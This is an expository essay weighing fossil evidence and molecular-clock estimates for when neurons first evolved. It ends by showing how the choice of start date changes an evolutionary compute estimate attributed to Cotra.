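Nerve tissue decays so quickly that palaeontologists nearly always have to infer its presence, often from the animal's place on the family tree. A cnidarian fossil, for example, shows that the cnidarian and bilaterian lineages had already split, so neurons existed by then if both groups inherited them from a common ancestor. Palaeontologists can also infer neurons from behaviour, because some trails and burrows seem too complicated for an animal without neurons.

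Each inference gives only a minimum age. A lineage enters the fossil record only once its members are large or common enough to leave a mark and live where sediment can preserve it. Neurons could be anywhere from a few million to a few hundred million years older than the earliest such fossil.

If cnidarians and bilaterians evolved neurons separately, a crown-group cnidarian fossil would still show that some animals had neurons by then, but dating neurons in the human line would require a crown-group bilaterian fossil.

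The best dates come from volcanic ash. Ash often contains crystals of zircon, which take in uranium but almost no lead as they form. The uranium then decays to lead at a known rate, so the ratio of the two gives the crystal's age. Where there is no ash near a fossil, geologists match the surrounding rocks or fossils with dated ones elsewhere, which is less reliable.

Ediacaran fossils are also difficult to identify, because many are only impressions of soft bodies that look unlike anything alive today. Dunn, Liu and Donoghue (2017), in *Ediacaran developmental biology*, list algae, fungi, lichens and single-celled organisms among the rival interpretations.

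### Trails and what could have made them

The oldest plausible animal trails are in rocks about 565 million years old at Mistaken Point, Newfoundland. *Haootia quadriformis n. gen., n. sp., interpreted as a muscular cnidarian impression* (Liu, Matthews and colleagues, 2014) mentions horizontal trails there with crescent-shaped internal divisions and attributes the trails to muscular animals.

In *Early animal evolution and the origins of nervous systems* (2015), Graham Budd, a palaeontologist at Uppsala University, accepted these as the oldest known signs of organisms disturbing the sediment. He doubted two other claims, one of which would put burrowing bilaterians before 585 Ma. He objected that the fossils might come from the Permian, hundreds of millions of years later, or might not be animal trails.

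Nobody has found the animal that made the Mistaken Point trails. It might have resembled a sea anemone, since some living anemones leave trails with faint crescent-shaped ridges, according to *Sediment disturbance by Ediacaran bulldozers and the roots of the Cambrian explosion*. An anemone-like animal would probably be a cnidarian, and its place on the evolutionary tree would then imply that it had neurons. But the trails alone cannot establish this.

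Movement alone doesn't prove that an animal had neurons, since placozoans glide and feed without them. Budd notes that placozoans, sponge larvae and single-celled foraminifera could all leave trails. Computer models can produce quite complicated trails from a few simple rules, so a winding path need not reflect a complicated nervous system.

Some trails are harder to explain this way. Most Ediacaran trails are at most a few millimetres wide and wander gently just below the surface of the seabed. Some have raised banks on both sides, where the animal pushed sediment aside. An animal as thin as a placozoan would probably struggle to do this. The banks don't require muscles, because anemones and flatworms creeping on cilia can also leave raised edges, but those animals do have neurons.

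Trails from near the end of the Ediacaran are more convincing. The "bulldozers" in the title made looping trails that often crossed themselves, and they packed sediment behind them as they moved. The trails clustered in some patches of seabed, perhaps where there was more food. *Penetrative trace fossils from the late Ediacaran of Mongolia* describes U-shaped burrows like those some worms live in today. A worm draws water in through one opening and expels waste through the other, which suits an animal with a front end, a back end and a complete gut. Both studies attribute the traces to bilaterians.

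This identification depends on what living animals do, not on a theory of how many neurons a burrow requires. Budd attributes even the simple trails that appear from about 560 Ma to bilaterians, because only bilaterians make such trails today. The trails are therefore indirect evidence of neurons, since they identify their makers as bilaterians, whose ancestry implies that they had neurons. This argument is strong for the late burrows, reasonable for the simple trails, and weaker for the trails at Mistaken Point, which several kinds of organism could have made.

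### *Haootia* and *Auroralumina*

Two body fossils of around the same age may be cnidarians. *Haootia quadriformis*, also from Newfoundland, seems to preserve muscle. Its body is a roughly rectangular sheet, about 5 by 7 centimetres, made of bundled fibres that run into branching arms at the corners. The fibres twist and overlap, and no other fossil on the same surface has similar ones. Liu and colleagues concluded that they were probably the muscles of a cnidarian resembling a stalked jellyfish, which lives on the seabed. They thought this more likely than an alga, a crumpled skin or marks left by something dragging in a current.

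Dunn, Kenchington and colleagues (2022), in *A crown-group cnidarian from the Ediacaran of Charnwood Forest, UK*, were less sure. They objected that the muscles, as described, would not suit the way any living cnidarian feeds. They also could not tell which life stage the fossil represented, so they left it out of their family tree.

In *The Palaeobiology of Two Crown Group Cnidarians*, McIlroy, Pasinetti and colleagues (2024) re-examined the *Haootia* specimen and argued that earlier researchers had misread it. On their account, some of the supposed ring muscles run lengthwise into the arms, and a large disc beside the body is not connected to it. The team also described *Mamsetia*, a similar fossil with four arms, the usual number in stalked jellyfish, whereas *Haootia* has eight. The new material strengthens the case that *Haootia* was a cnidarian, but several of the team, including Duncan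 McIlroy, also worked on the original description, so an independent study would help.

*Haootia*'s age is less certain than the usual figures suggest. The 2014 study gives about 560 Ma and the 2024 study about 565 Ma, but nobody had precisely dated its beds. The 2024 estimate depends on matching rock layers, which the team warns is unreliable over hundreds of kilometres. *Haootia* comes from the Fermeuse Formation, and McIlroy (2026), in *Edrathina obditchia, an Ediacaran stem-group ctenophore from the Fermeuse Formation of Newfoundland*, gives an age of about 551 Ma for another site in that formation. The two sites may differ in age, but *Haootia* is a poor basis for a precise minimum age.

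*Auroralumina attenboroughii*, from Charnwood Forest in England, has a better-known age and a more secure place on the evolutionary tree. The only specimen is about 20 centimetres long and consists of two stiff goblets that branch from a common base. At least 30 short tentacles emerge from the better-preserved goblet. The goblets left deeper, sharper impressions than the soft organisms around them, so they were probably tougher. Many fossil cnidarians had a similar casing, with flat sides separated by grooves.

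Dunn and colleagues compared 348 features across 108 living and fossil groups. Their analysis placed *Auroralumina* near the base of the medusozoans, the branch of cnidarians that includes jellyfish and *Hydra*. This would make it a crown-group cnidarian, since the medusozoans had already separated from the branch that includes corals and anemones. The result held when they required comb jellies to be the first branch of the animal tree.

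The main weakness is that all this depends on one specimen. Sediment hides its base, its tentacles overlap, and the team acknowledges some doubt about its symmetry. However, a mistake about its exact position among the cnidarians would not matter much if neurons arose before the split from bilaterians, because any member of the cnidarian lineage would then be evidence that neurons had already evolved.

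Dunn's team gives an age of 557–562 Ma for *Auroralumina*. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* uses a minimum of 561.1 Ma, the lower limit of an older measurement of 563 ± 1.9 Ma. A newer measurement of the same formation gives 556.6 ± 6.4 Ma, so the fossil could be as young as 550.2 Ma. The paper uses the older measurement because it is more precise and supposedly falls entirely within the newer range, but the two ranges overlap only between 561.1 and 563.0 Ma. An age of about 561 Ma fits both measurements, but a cautious minimum would be 550 Ma.

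An older cnidarian would move the minimum back considerably. Some researchers have proposed that certain Lantian fossils from China, which are 602 ± 7 million years old, are cnidarians. *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals* finds the case unconvincing because it depends on vaguely tentacle-like shapes. These fossils could be algae, like most of the others at the site.

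### *Dickinsonia*, *Kimberella* and *Ikaria*

Ediacaran rocks near Russia's White Sea contain fossils of both bodies and trails. In 2000 Mark Martin and colleagues dated zircons from a volcanic ash bed in these rocks to about 555 Ma. Some of the fossils lie below the ash, so they must be at least that old.

*Dickinsonia*, one of the best-known organisms in these rocks, was a flat, ribbed oval. In 2018 Ilya Bobrovskiy and colleagues analysed thin films of organic matter on White Sea specimens. The films contained mainly the remains of cholesterol, while the surrounding sediment contained mainly the remains of sterols typical of green algae. This is good evidence that *Dickinsonia* was an animal and not a lichen or a giant single-celled organism. But it doesn't show that *Dickinsonia* had neurons, because animals without neurons also have cholesterol in their cell membranes.

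*Dickinsonia*'s shape and growth provide some evidence about its place on the evolutionary tree. *Highly regulated growth and development of the Ediacara macrofossil Dickinsonia costata* notes that it had two sides as well as a front and a back, and that it added new parts at one end, much as bilaterians do. But nobody has found a mouth or gut in it, and the paper concludes that it probably was not a crown-group bilaterian.

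Some palaeontologists have instead compared *Dickinsonia* with placozoans, which also lack a mouth and gut. If it was related to placozoans, it could have moved and fed without neurons. It might still imply that neurons existed. On Laumer's tree, where placozoans are the sister group of cnidarians, a placozoan relative could have lived only after the bilaterian lineage had split off. Because these inferences depend on unresolved relationships, *Dickinsonia* adds little to the case for neurons.

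*Kimberella* is much better evidence. It was a thick-bodied animal that could grow to more than 10 centimetres, and palaeontologists have found it with repeated sets of scratch marks. *Developmental processes in Ediacara macrofossils* interprets the marks as evidence that the animal moved around and scraped food from microbial mats on the seabed, using a proboscis at one end. It may also have had a muscular foot. Placozoans have no proboscis, and none of their behaviour resembles this repeated scraping.

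Some researchers consider *Kimberella* an early mollusc. Budd thinks its relationships are highly unclear, though he accepts that it was an animal and perhaps a bilaterian. It would set a minimum age of 555 Ma for neurons if it was any kind of bilaterian, or even a cnidarian, though its proboscis and scratch marks make a cnidarian unlikely. If it was a mollusc, most of the major branches of bilaterians had probably separated by then, and neurons would be considerably older than this minimum.

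*Ikaria*, a fossil animal from South Australia, may have made a common type of burrow. In 2020 Scott Evans and colleagues used laser scans to identify oval impressions about the size of a grain of rice, with one end wider than the other. The animals were the right size to have made nearby burrows called *Helminthoidichnites*. The usual age of about 555 Ma is less secure than the White Sea date because it depends on matching similar fossils between Australia and Russia.

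The impressions preserve little anatomy, and the organisms that left them may not have been bilaterians. But palaeontologists had already widely accepted that bilaterians made the burrows, so that interpretation does not depend on *Ikaria*. If *Ikaria* did make the burrows, it suggests how small and simple an early burrowing bilaterian could be.

### Comb jellies and fossil nerves

Fossil nerves show that an animal had neurons without any inference from its relatives or behaviour. In 2021 Luke Parry and colleagues described comb jellies from the Cambrian of Utah, including one with nerves preserved as dark films of carbon. Long nerves connected the sensory organ at one end to a ring around the mouth. Living comb jellies have a different layout, so their nervous systems have changed since the Cambrian. The fossils come from the Marjum Formation, which *Exceptionally Preserved Jellyfishes from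 the Middle Cambrian* dates to about 505 Ma.

Cambrian arthropods have also left fossil brains and nerve cords. Ortega-Hernández, Lerosey-Aubril and Pates (2019), in *Proclivity of nervous system preservation in Cambrian Burgess Shale-type deposits*, found matching parts of the nervous system in specimens of *Alalcomenaeus* from two rock formations, which makes it less likely that the dark stains in these fossils are accidents of decay. Fossils of other arthropods extend the direct record to the early Cambrian, around 520 Ma. These animals already had brains, so neurons must have existed well before then.

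No Ediacaran comb jelly preserves nerves, and it is uncertain which fossils are comb jellies. The best-known candidate is *Eoandromeda*, a late Ediacaran fossil with eight spiral arms. Some researchers interpret the arms as comb rows. Others think it lived on the seabed, where comb rows for swimming would have been little use.

A single specimen from Jiangchuan in south-west China looks more like a comb jelly. Li, Wei and colleagues, in *The dawn of the Phanerozoic*, describe it as 18 millimetres long, with about seven visible bands crossed by regular lines. They interpret the bands as comb rows and estimate that the animal had more than eight, as many Cambrian comb jellies did. The University of Oxford's *Spectacular fossil treasure trove pushes back origins of complex animals* (2026) dates the site to 554–539 Ma. If the identification is right, the animal probably swam with its comb rows,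 and coordinating them would probably have required neurons, though the fossil shows none.

*Edrathina*, which McIlroy described in September 2026, had a broad disc for holding on to the seabed, a cup-shaped body and at least six stiff limbs with side branches. McIlroy considers it a stem-group comb jelly because it resembles some Cambrian animals that he places in that group. Even if he is right, it may not have had neurons, because comb jellies could have evolved their own later.

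Confirming these fossils would therefore do more to date the comb jelly body plan than to date the first neurons. An earlier cnidarian such as *Auroralumina* already implies that the comb jelly lineage existed, because that lineage branched off before cnidarians did.

### Whether the fossil record is a fair guide

Budd argues that nervous systems arose at about the time the fossils suggest, in the second half of the Ediacaran, or after roughly 587 Ma. Fossil trails start simple and become larger, deeper and more complicated towards the Cambrian. He thinks it very unlikely that animals evolved complex bodies and brains long before then without leaving a trace.

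Budd's argument is partly about why animals would need complex nervous systems. These systems help animals find food, move and avoid one another, and he doubts that these needs could have become so complex in tiny animals drifting in the water. He thinks complex nervous systems developed in fairly large animals that already moved and fed on the seabed, as other animals around them created new opportunities and dangers.

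One objection is that small, soft animals rarely leave fossils or trails. *Survival and selection biases in early animal evolution* accepts that there could be a huge gap between the origin of early animals and their first fossils if they had all resembled some simple living flatworms. But it notes that such flatworms may have had larger ancestors, and that large bilaterians, if common, should have left trails.

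This is a good argument against a long hidden history of large, active animals, but it is much weaker for small ones. A millimetre-long animal with a simple nerve net might have left no recognisable trail, and an early comb jelly drifting in the water would not have touched the seabed. Budd could therefore be right about brains even if the first neurons appeared much earlier.

The trails also need not directly reflect the evolution of nervous systems. Budd himself points out that Ediacaran animals may have stayed near the surface because the sediment below lacked oxygen. When animals later moved into lakes, their trails were also fairly simple at first, though some were more complex than any from the Ediacaran. Animals had long had nervous systems by then, so simple trails can result from a difficult environment.

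Recent discoveries show how much the fossil record depends on preservation. At Jiangchuan, Li and colleagues examined more than 700 fossils, most of them algae, preserved mainly as thin carbon films. Such films are common at well-known Cambrian sites but rare in the Ediacaran. Previously, palaeontologists had only four disputed genera of Ediacaran bilaterian body fossils. Jiangchuan added several kinds, including 185 specimens of a worm that anchored itself with a disc and could push out a long feeding structure. The team argues that pushing out this structure would have required muscles found only in bilaterians.

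Four other specimens resemble early relatives of starfish and acorn worms. Both groups are deuterostomes, the branch of bilaterians that includes humans. If the identification is right, deuterostomes already existed when these animals lived, and the last common ancestor of living bilaterians had lived even earlier.

This partly answers an objection in *At the Origin of Animals* to claims of advanced Ediacaran bilaterians. The essay argues that if one such animal existed, many of its relatives must have existed too, and asks where they were. Some now seem to have been in a kind of rock that palaeontologists had rarely found. *The terminal Ediacaran Tongshan Lagerstätte from South China* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports another site with similar preservation, from about 551 to 544 Ma, so more of these relatives may be found.

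But both sites date from the last part of the Ediacaran, when Budd would also expect bilaterians. They show that the record can miss entire communities, but not that those communities existed tens of millions of years earlier. *Auroralumina* is a stronger challenge to his account. In 2015 he wrote that searches had found no convincing crown-group member of any animal phylum before the very end of the Ediacaran, and *Auroralumina* seems to be a crown-group cnidarian from around 560 Ma. That would mean cnidarians had a longer earlier history, though it does not show how long.

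### The firmest minimum date

The firmest minimum age for the origin of neurons is about 555 Ma. The date comes directly from volcanic ash, and rocks of that age contain both *Kimberella* and simple trails that probably belong to bilaterians. The minimum would still hold if either the trails or the body fossil had been misidentified. *Auroralumina* is probably a few million years older, but it is a single specimen, and the newer measurement of its rocks does not exclude an age younger than 555 Ma. The Mistaken Point trails would move the minimum back to 565 Ma if researchers could show that an animal with neurons made them.

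This minimum applies to the human line if cnidarians and bilaterians inherited neurons from a common ancestor. If bilaterians evolved their own neurons, the 555-million-year-old animals might have branched off before those neurons evolved, although their behaviour makes this unlikely. In that case, the deuterostomes from Jiangchuan would give a safer minimum of 539 Ma for the human line, based on the youngest age of the site.

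## Molecular clocks and the earliest possible date

Fossils show that neurons existed by about 555 Ma. To find out how much earlier they could have evolved, biologists use molecular clocks, which date the forks in the animal tree from genetic differences. The date of a fork helps narrow down when neurons evolved only if we know whether they evolved before or after it.

### Rate and time

Biologists measure genetic change in substitutions per site. A site is one position in a protein, and a substitution replaces the amino acid there with another. Suppose a lineage has accumulated 0.30 substitutions per site since it split from its sister group, at a rate of 5e-10 per site per year. Then the split happened 0.30 ÷ 5e-10 = 600 million years ago. If the rate was a fifth lower, at 4e-10, the same 0.30 substitutions took 750 million years, and at 3e-10 they took a billion.

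Biologists have to estimate the 0.30 by comparing living species, whose differences include the changes in both lineages since the split. They also have to estimate how many sites changed more than once, where a later change hides an earlier one. With enough sequence data they can estimate the total change fairly well, but more data will not separate the rate from the time, because a slow rate over a long period leaves the same differences as a fast rate over a short one.

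The rate therefore has to come from a date that biologists already know or assume. The 5e-10 in this example is the starting average rate in *Uncertainty in the Timing of Origin of Animals* (dos Reis, Thawornwattana and colleagues, 2015). The researchers calculated it by comparing the proteins of *Hydra* and a sea urchin, assuming the two lineages split about 636 Ma. Their analysis could arrive at a different rate if the data required it.

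Early studies used a strict clock, which assumes that genes change at a constant rate. In 1996 Gregory Wray and colleagues used one to date early splits among bilaterians to an average of 1.0 to 1.2 billion years ago. Since bilaterians have neurons, this would make neurons more than a billion years old. But the dates differed between genes, according to *beyond rocks vs clocks*, a post on the palaeontology blog Extinct. Haemoglobin genes gave about 1.6 billion years and cytochrome oxidase genes about 800 million, so at least some of these genes had not changed at a constant rate.

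### Letting the rate vary

Biologists now mostly use relaxed clocks, which allow the rate to differ between branches of the tree. In an independent-rates model, each branch's rate is unrelated to those of its neighbours. In an autocorrelated model, a branch tends to have a rate similar to that of the branch it came from. Dos Reis's team dated the last common ancestor of living animals to 833–681 Ma with independent rates and 764–650 Ma with autocorrelated rates.

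The rates seem to have varied widely. Under the autocorrelated model, dos Reis and colleagues calculated that the rates of different lineages would span about two orders of magnitude after 500 million years of evolution, so a rate measured in one part of the tree is a poor guide to the rate in another.

A relaxed clock can still produce very old dates if it fails to vary the rate of evolution. *RelTime Rates Collapse to a Strict Clock* criticises a later study that used the RelTime software to put the origin of animals more than a billion years ago. RelTime had failed to vary the rate during early animal evolution. The later study's researchers had also assumed a range of ages for the oldest split that favoured an ancient date, and their margin of error included dates younger than a billion years.

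### Minimum and maximum ages

Biologists tie a relaxed clock to the geological timescale with calibrations, which limit how young or old certain splits can be. A minimum age comes from the oldest fossil of either sister group. A maximum age is harder to justify because it depends on the absence of fossils. Researchers look for a deposit that preserved soft-bodied organisms well but contains no member of the group, and infer that the group had probably not evolved yet. They usually allow a small chance, often 2.5%, that the group is older than the maximum.

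Minimum ages do little to limit how old the estimates can get. When Dos Reis's team replaced *Kimberella*, which they dated to about 553 Ma, with a 532-million-year-old mollusc as the oldest evidence of certain bilaterians, the estimated dates hardly changed. Maximum ages matter much more, because without one the software can always fit an older split by using a slower rate.

Calibrations also affect one another, since an ancestor must be older than its descendants. In *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* (2024), Emily Carlisle and colleagues allowed the last common ancestor of living bilaterians to be anywhere from 591 to 532 million years old. Before using any protein sequences, the software narrowed this range to 589–569 Ma to make it consistent with the limits on other splits. The sequences then narrowed it to 578–568 Ma in the team's main analysis, but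 the calibrations had already excluded most of the original range.

### Why recent estimates are younger

Dos Reis's team combined its analyses and dated the last common ancestor of living animals to 833–650 Ma. Carlisle's team dated it to 613–593 Ma. Both teams used similar relaxed clocks, and Carlisle's team attributes its younger dates mainly to new calibrations.

These calibrations depend on two fossil deposits in China. Geologists have redated the Lantian deposit, which contains algae but no convincing animals, from about 635 to about 602 Ma. Carlisle's team used it to set a maximum age of 609 Ma for the last common ancestor of living animals, whereas dos Reis's team had allowed an age of up to 833 Ma. The Weng'an deposit, redated from about 609 to 587 Ma, contains fossils that resemble embryos. Some palaeontologists had interpreted them as animals, but Carlisle's team thinks they more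 likely belong to relatives of animals. The team used this deposit to set a maximum age of 591 Ma for the split between cnidarians and bilaterians.

*Independent origins of spicules reconcile paleontological and molecular evidence* (Rossi, Keating and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar date from different sequence data. The researchers compared 133 genes from 70 species, 64 of them sponges, and dated the last common ancestor of living animals to 616.9–605.9 Ma. Their result gives only limited support to the earlier date, because they also used Lantian to set a maximum of 609 Ma, and two of them had worked on Carlisle's study.

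The range extends well past 609 Ma, although the team had initially given older dates only a 2.5% chance. The sequences may therefore support an older date than the calibration easily allows. Some of Carlisle's analyses also exceeded the limit, by up to 19 million years. Carlisle's team suggests that this may partly reflect how tightly the calibrations constrain one another.

Whether comb jellies or sponges branched off first is disputed, but the answer makes little difference to these dates. Carlisle's team put the last common ancestor at 616–595 Ma if comb jellies branched off first and 610–592 Ma if sponges did.

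### Whether animals were really absent

In October 2026, Orin Lole Durbin and colleagues challenged both Chinese calibrations in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*. They compared Weng'an with the Kheseen deposit in Mongolia, which formed between about 550 and 526 Ma. The two deposits share several microfossil species, and phosphate minerals in both preserve details less than a thousandth of a millimetre across. Animals certainly existed when the Kheseen rocks formed, yet the team found no definite animal fossils in them. Animal fossils may likewise be missing from Weng'an because conditions there were unsuitable for living animals or for preserving them.

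Lantian has a similar problem. The younger Miaohe deposit, also in China, formed around 551 Ma. It preserves mostly algae as carbon films and contains no definite animals, but the Jiangchuan deposit, from the same region and roughly the same time, contains many. The lack of definite animals in an algae-rich deposit like Lantian is therefore weak evidence that animals had not evolved.

The lack of recognisable animals is still weak evidence that animals did not yet exist. Kheseen has yielded only 16 species of these microfossils, compared with more than 50 at Weng'an, and phosphate deposits from the Cambrian do contain animal embryos. Suppose that half of such deposits would lack recognisable animals even if animals lived nearby. Finding none would then halve the odds that animals existed, which is much weaker evidence than the 97.5% confidence that a typical maximum age implies.

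Lole Durbin and colleagues then reran Carlisle's clock with older maximum ages, keeping the protein data and the clock model the same. They took most of these ages from older deposits that preserve soft organisms but contain no recognisable animals. They set the oldest limit, 2,300 Ma, at the first rise of oxygen in the atmosphere, because animals could not have lived with the tiny amounts available before then. The table shows how closely the estimates follow the maximum age. Figures are in Ma, rounded to the nearest million years.

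| Analysis | Maximum age set for living animals' last common ancestor | Last common ancestor of living animals | Cnidarian–bilaterian split | Last common ancestor of living bilaterians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlisle and colleagues | 609 | 613–593 | 591–578 | 582–569 |
| Rossi and colleagues | 609 | 617–606 | At most 573, set in advance | Not estimated |
| Lole Durbin and colleagues, Chuar Group | About 751 | 773–719 | 735–683 | 693–642 |
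| Lole Durbin and colleagues, Bitter Springs Group | About 830 | 844–737 | 793–697 | 734–651 |
| Lole Durbin and colleagues, rise of oxygen | About 2,300 | 904–724 | 839–689 | 760–650 |
| dos Reis and colleagues | 833 | 833–650 | 746–626 | 688–596 |

This effect has a limit. Maximums of 1,000 Ma and 2,300 Ma gave almost the same date for the last common ancestor of living animals, about 814 ± 90 Ma. The protein data and the calibrations on younger splits therefore also constrain the date, though very loosely.

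Lole Durbin's team favours a date between 800 and 700 Ma. This date depends on the absence of animals from older deposits, so it has the same weakness as the younger dates. The team acknowledges that the evidence for these maximum ages falls far short of what they would like. Their results show that Carlisle's dates are much less certain than the narrow ranges suggest, but do not establish that animals are 100 million years older.

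### Budd and Mann's objection to old dates

Graham Budd argues that nervous systems arose at about the time the fossils suggest, and he thinks the clocks have a more basic problem. He and the statistician Richard Mann argue in *Survival and selection biases in early animal evolution* (2020) that some clocks overstate the ages of unusually large groups.

The argument starts with simple models in which every species has the same chance of splitting in two and the same chance of dying out. By luck, some groups end up much larger than others, and the large ones have usually produced many lineages early in their history. Biologists who study the largest living groups are therefore studying the ones most likely to have had such an early burst. If proteins also changed faster during the burst, a clock set to the slower rate of later periods will date the group's origin too early.

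In the earlier example, 0.30 substitutions at 5e-10 a year took 600 million years. If the first 0.10 had accumulated three times as fast, it would have taken only 67 million years. The remaining 0.20 would still have taken 400 million, so the true age would be 467 million years. A relaxed clock can partly correct for this if only some branches sped up. A burst that affected all the early branches at once is much harder to distinguish from a longer history.

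Nobody knows whether early animals had such a burst of molecular change. *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution* estimated that anatomy changed fastest near the start of the Cambrian. This result held on the study's main timescale, an older one, and one based on Budd and Mann's dates. But anatomy can change quickly without hundreds of proteins also changing faster.

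Carlisle's team replies that arthropods are an enormous group, yet clock estimates of their age (588–545 Ma) are compatible with fossil estimates of about 550 Ma or later. *Diversification dynamics of total-, stem-, and crown-groups* also argues that the way groups grow and shrink is compatible with clock dates. These replies make it less likely that this bias explains every old date, but the size of any error remains uncertain.

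Budd and Mann also argue from the order in which fossils appear. By their reading, the first signs of animals date to about 571 million years ago (Ma). The branch that includes cnidarians and bilaterians appears at about 566 Ma, bilaterians at 556 Ma, members of the bilaterian crown group at 546 Ma and one of its main subgroups at 535 Ma. Each group is part of the one before it, so they must have evolved in this order. Budd and Mann simulated random delays between each group's origin and its entry into the fossil record. When the average delay was more than about 10 million years, the groups seldom appeared in the right order.

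This is good evidence against long, unrelated delays, but weaker evidence against delays with a common cause. For example, rising oxygen might have allowed simple animals to become large first and more active ones later, so the groups could have appeared in the fossil record in order, long after they evolved.

Budd and Mann's timescale puts the last common ancestor of living animals at about 565 Ma and that of living bilaterians at about 545 Ma. The first date is hard to reconcile with *Charnia*, a frond-shaped fossil from about 574 Ma, if Carlisle's team is right that it belonged to the lineage leading to cnidarians and bilaterians. *Charnia* apparently had no nervous system.

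### Claims of much older animals

A convincing animal fossil from before the Ediacaran would rule out the youngest molecular clock dates. Elizabeth Turner has proposed the most striking candidate, networks of fine tubes in rocks about 890 million years old that she interprets as the remains of sponges. Living keratose sponges, such as bath sponges, have similar skeletons made of tough protein fibres instead of minerals. Rossi and colleagues object that the rocks show no other sponge anatomy, that nobody has explained how such a skeleton would have survived, and that ordinary sedimentary processes could have formed the tubes.

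Keratose sponges are also a late branch within the sponges. If one lived 890 Ma, the last common ancestor of living animals was considerably older. That would be difficult to fit even within the 904–724 Ma range that Lole Durbin's team obtained with the loosest maximum ages. Branching tubes are too simple a shape to outweigh this difficulty.

The chemical evidence is better. Sterols, which are fatty molecules in cell membranes, can survive in rock as more stable compounds called steranes. Rocks older than 635 Ma contain two unusual steranes that match sterols made by demosponges, the largest group of living sponges. But other organisms also make traces of these sterols, and critics argue that ordinary algal sterols could have turned into the same steranes after burial. Dos Reis's team also mentions bacteria living inside sponges as a possible source.

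Later work has identified two more steranes in these rocks. Together, the compounds occur in proportions close to those in living demosponges, a pattern that trace contamination or a single chemical accident would not easily explain. Lole Durbin's team describes an "emerging consensus" that sponges existed by at least 650 Ma. That overstates the agreement, since Rossi's study, published nine months earlier, treats the chemical evidence as contentious and leaves it out of its calibrations. Even so, these steranes are the strongest direct evidence against the younger clocks. Demosponges are only one branch of the sponges, so if they made these compounds, the last common ancestor of living animals lived before 650 Ma.

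A third compound, cryostane, occurs in rocks about 750 million years old. Some researchers have proposed that sponges made it, but no living animal is known to produce the matching sterol.

### The missing spicules

Many living sponges contain spicules, tiny needles or stars of glass-like silica or calcium carbonate. Spicules survive well in rock, but the oldest undisputed ones are about 543 million years old. If sponges had spicules from the start and evolved before 700 million years ago, they left none in the fossil record for more than 150 million years. This gap seems to favour a late origin for sponges.

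The argument fails if the first sponges had no spicules. Rossi's team mapped the skeletons of living and fossil sponges onto the family tree to estimate what skeletons their ancestors had. All of the analyses favoured a last common ancestor of living sponges without spicules. Most gave at least a 92% chance that it lacked a mineral skeleton, and the lowest figure was 53%. Demosponges and glass sponges also build their silica spicules with different proteins, as one would expect if the spicules evolved separately.

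Rossi's team uses this result to explain how sponges could have existed for about 60 million years without leaving spicules. But soft sponges would explain a gap starting at 750 Ma as well as one starting at 610 Ma, so the missing spicules do not help us choose between the younger and older clocks.

### Whether neurons could be a billion years old

Cotra's 600 Ma was TimeTree's date for the split between animals and other eukaryotes. Animals split most recently from the choanoflagellates, which have no neurons, so even the date of that split gives only a maximum age for animal neurons.

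The split must also be older than the last common ancestor of living animals, so 600 Ma is probably too young for the split. That date happens to fall within Carlisle's range for the ancestor. Dos Reis's team notes that published estimates of the ancestor's age have ranged from 1,298 to 615 Ma.

A billion years could be a reasonable date for the split from choanoflagellates if the older clocks are right, but it has little support as a date for neurons. The 1996 estimate relied on a strict clock, and the later billion-year estimate relied on a clock that had failed to relax. Even with a maximum age of 2,300 Ma, Lole Durbin's range for the last common ancestor of living animals ends at about 904 Ma. *Scientific American* gives this ancestor an age of nearly a billion years, which is older than any range in the table.

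Neurons could be older than that ancestor if they arose only once and comb jellies branched off first. Nobody knows how long the animal lineage had existed by then, so a date of a billion years ago is not impossible. But it would require both an early molecular clock date and neurons that appeared at least 100 million years before the living animals that have them began to diverge, and no fossil or genetic evidence points to this.

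### What old splits would mean for early nervous systems

If the older clocks are right, animals with neurons may have lived for more than 100 million years without leaving a recognised fossil. *Early metazoan life* (2015) estimates that 150 to 200 million years of animal history are missing from the fossil record. Wray (2015) applied clock dates to early nervous systems in *Molecular clocks and the early evolution of metazoan nervous systems*. Small animals drifting in the water or living on the seabed would have needed only simple nervous systems to find food and mates and avoid harmful conditions. When larger predators appeared in the Cambrian, both hunting and escaping would have favoured better senses and faster reactions.

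*Moving and sensing without input and output* points out, however, that lineages could have separated early and evolved nervous systems much later, independently of one another. *Early metazoan life* suggests more narrowly that only complex nervous systems evolved separately, around the time animals became large. Simple neurons could then be old even if brains are more recent. This also fits the evidence that cnidarians and bilaterians inherited neurons from a common ancestor, whereas a late origin for all neurons would require the two groups to have evolved them separately.

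### Dates for the possible origins

If cnidarians and bilaterians inherited their neurons from a common ancestor, the most important dates are when the last common ancestor of living animals lived and when cnidarians and bilaterians split.

On Carlisle's clock, the ranges for these two events have midpoints of about 603 and 584 Ma, only 19 million years apart. Every split that matters to the disputes over comb jellies, sponges and placozoans falls between the two events. On Lole Durbin's older clocks, the events are still only 37 to 50 million years apart, because changing the maximum age moves both. With the Chuar Group as the maximum, for example, their central dates are 746 and 709 Ma.

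The choice of clock affects the date much more than the order of the branches does. The Chuar Group version puts the cnidarian–bilaterian split about 125 million years earlier than Carlisle's clock does. Placing the first neurons just before the last common ancestor of living animals, rather than just before that split, makes them only 20 to 50 million years older.

If cnidarians and bilaterians evolved neurons separately, the latest possible date for neurons in the human line is instead the date of the last common ancestor of living bilaterians. Carlisle's clock puts that ancestor at about 575 Ma, and Lole Durbin's older clocks put it between 667 and 705 Ma.

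## How the start date changes the compute figure

The candidate start dates range from about 540 million years ago, close to the youngest date that fossils allow, to a billion years ago. Cotra multiplies the time since the first neurons by a constant rate of 1e25 FLOP/s, so her total is proportional to that time. At about 3.16e7 seconds per year, the totals are as follows.

| Start date | What the date represents | Seconds | Total (FLOP) | Relative to 540 Ma |
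|---|---|---|---|---|
| 540 Ma | Roughly the start of the Cambrian | 1.70e16 | 1.7e41 | 1.00 |
| 555 Ma | Firmest minimum age from fossils | 1.75e16 | 1.8e41 | 1.03 |
| 600 Ma | Cotra's date before rounding | 1.89e16 | 1.9e41 | 1.11 |
| 610 Ma | Near the older end of Carlisle's range for the last common ancestor of living animals | 1.93e16 | 1.9e41 | 1.13 |
| 833 Ma | Older end of dos Reis's range for the same ancestor | 2.63e16 | 2.6e41 | 1.54 |
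| 1,000 Ma | Cotra's "~1 billion years" | 3.16e16 | 3.2e41 | 1.85 |

The oldest date gives 1.85 times the total of the youngest, a difference of 0.27 orders of magnitude.

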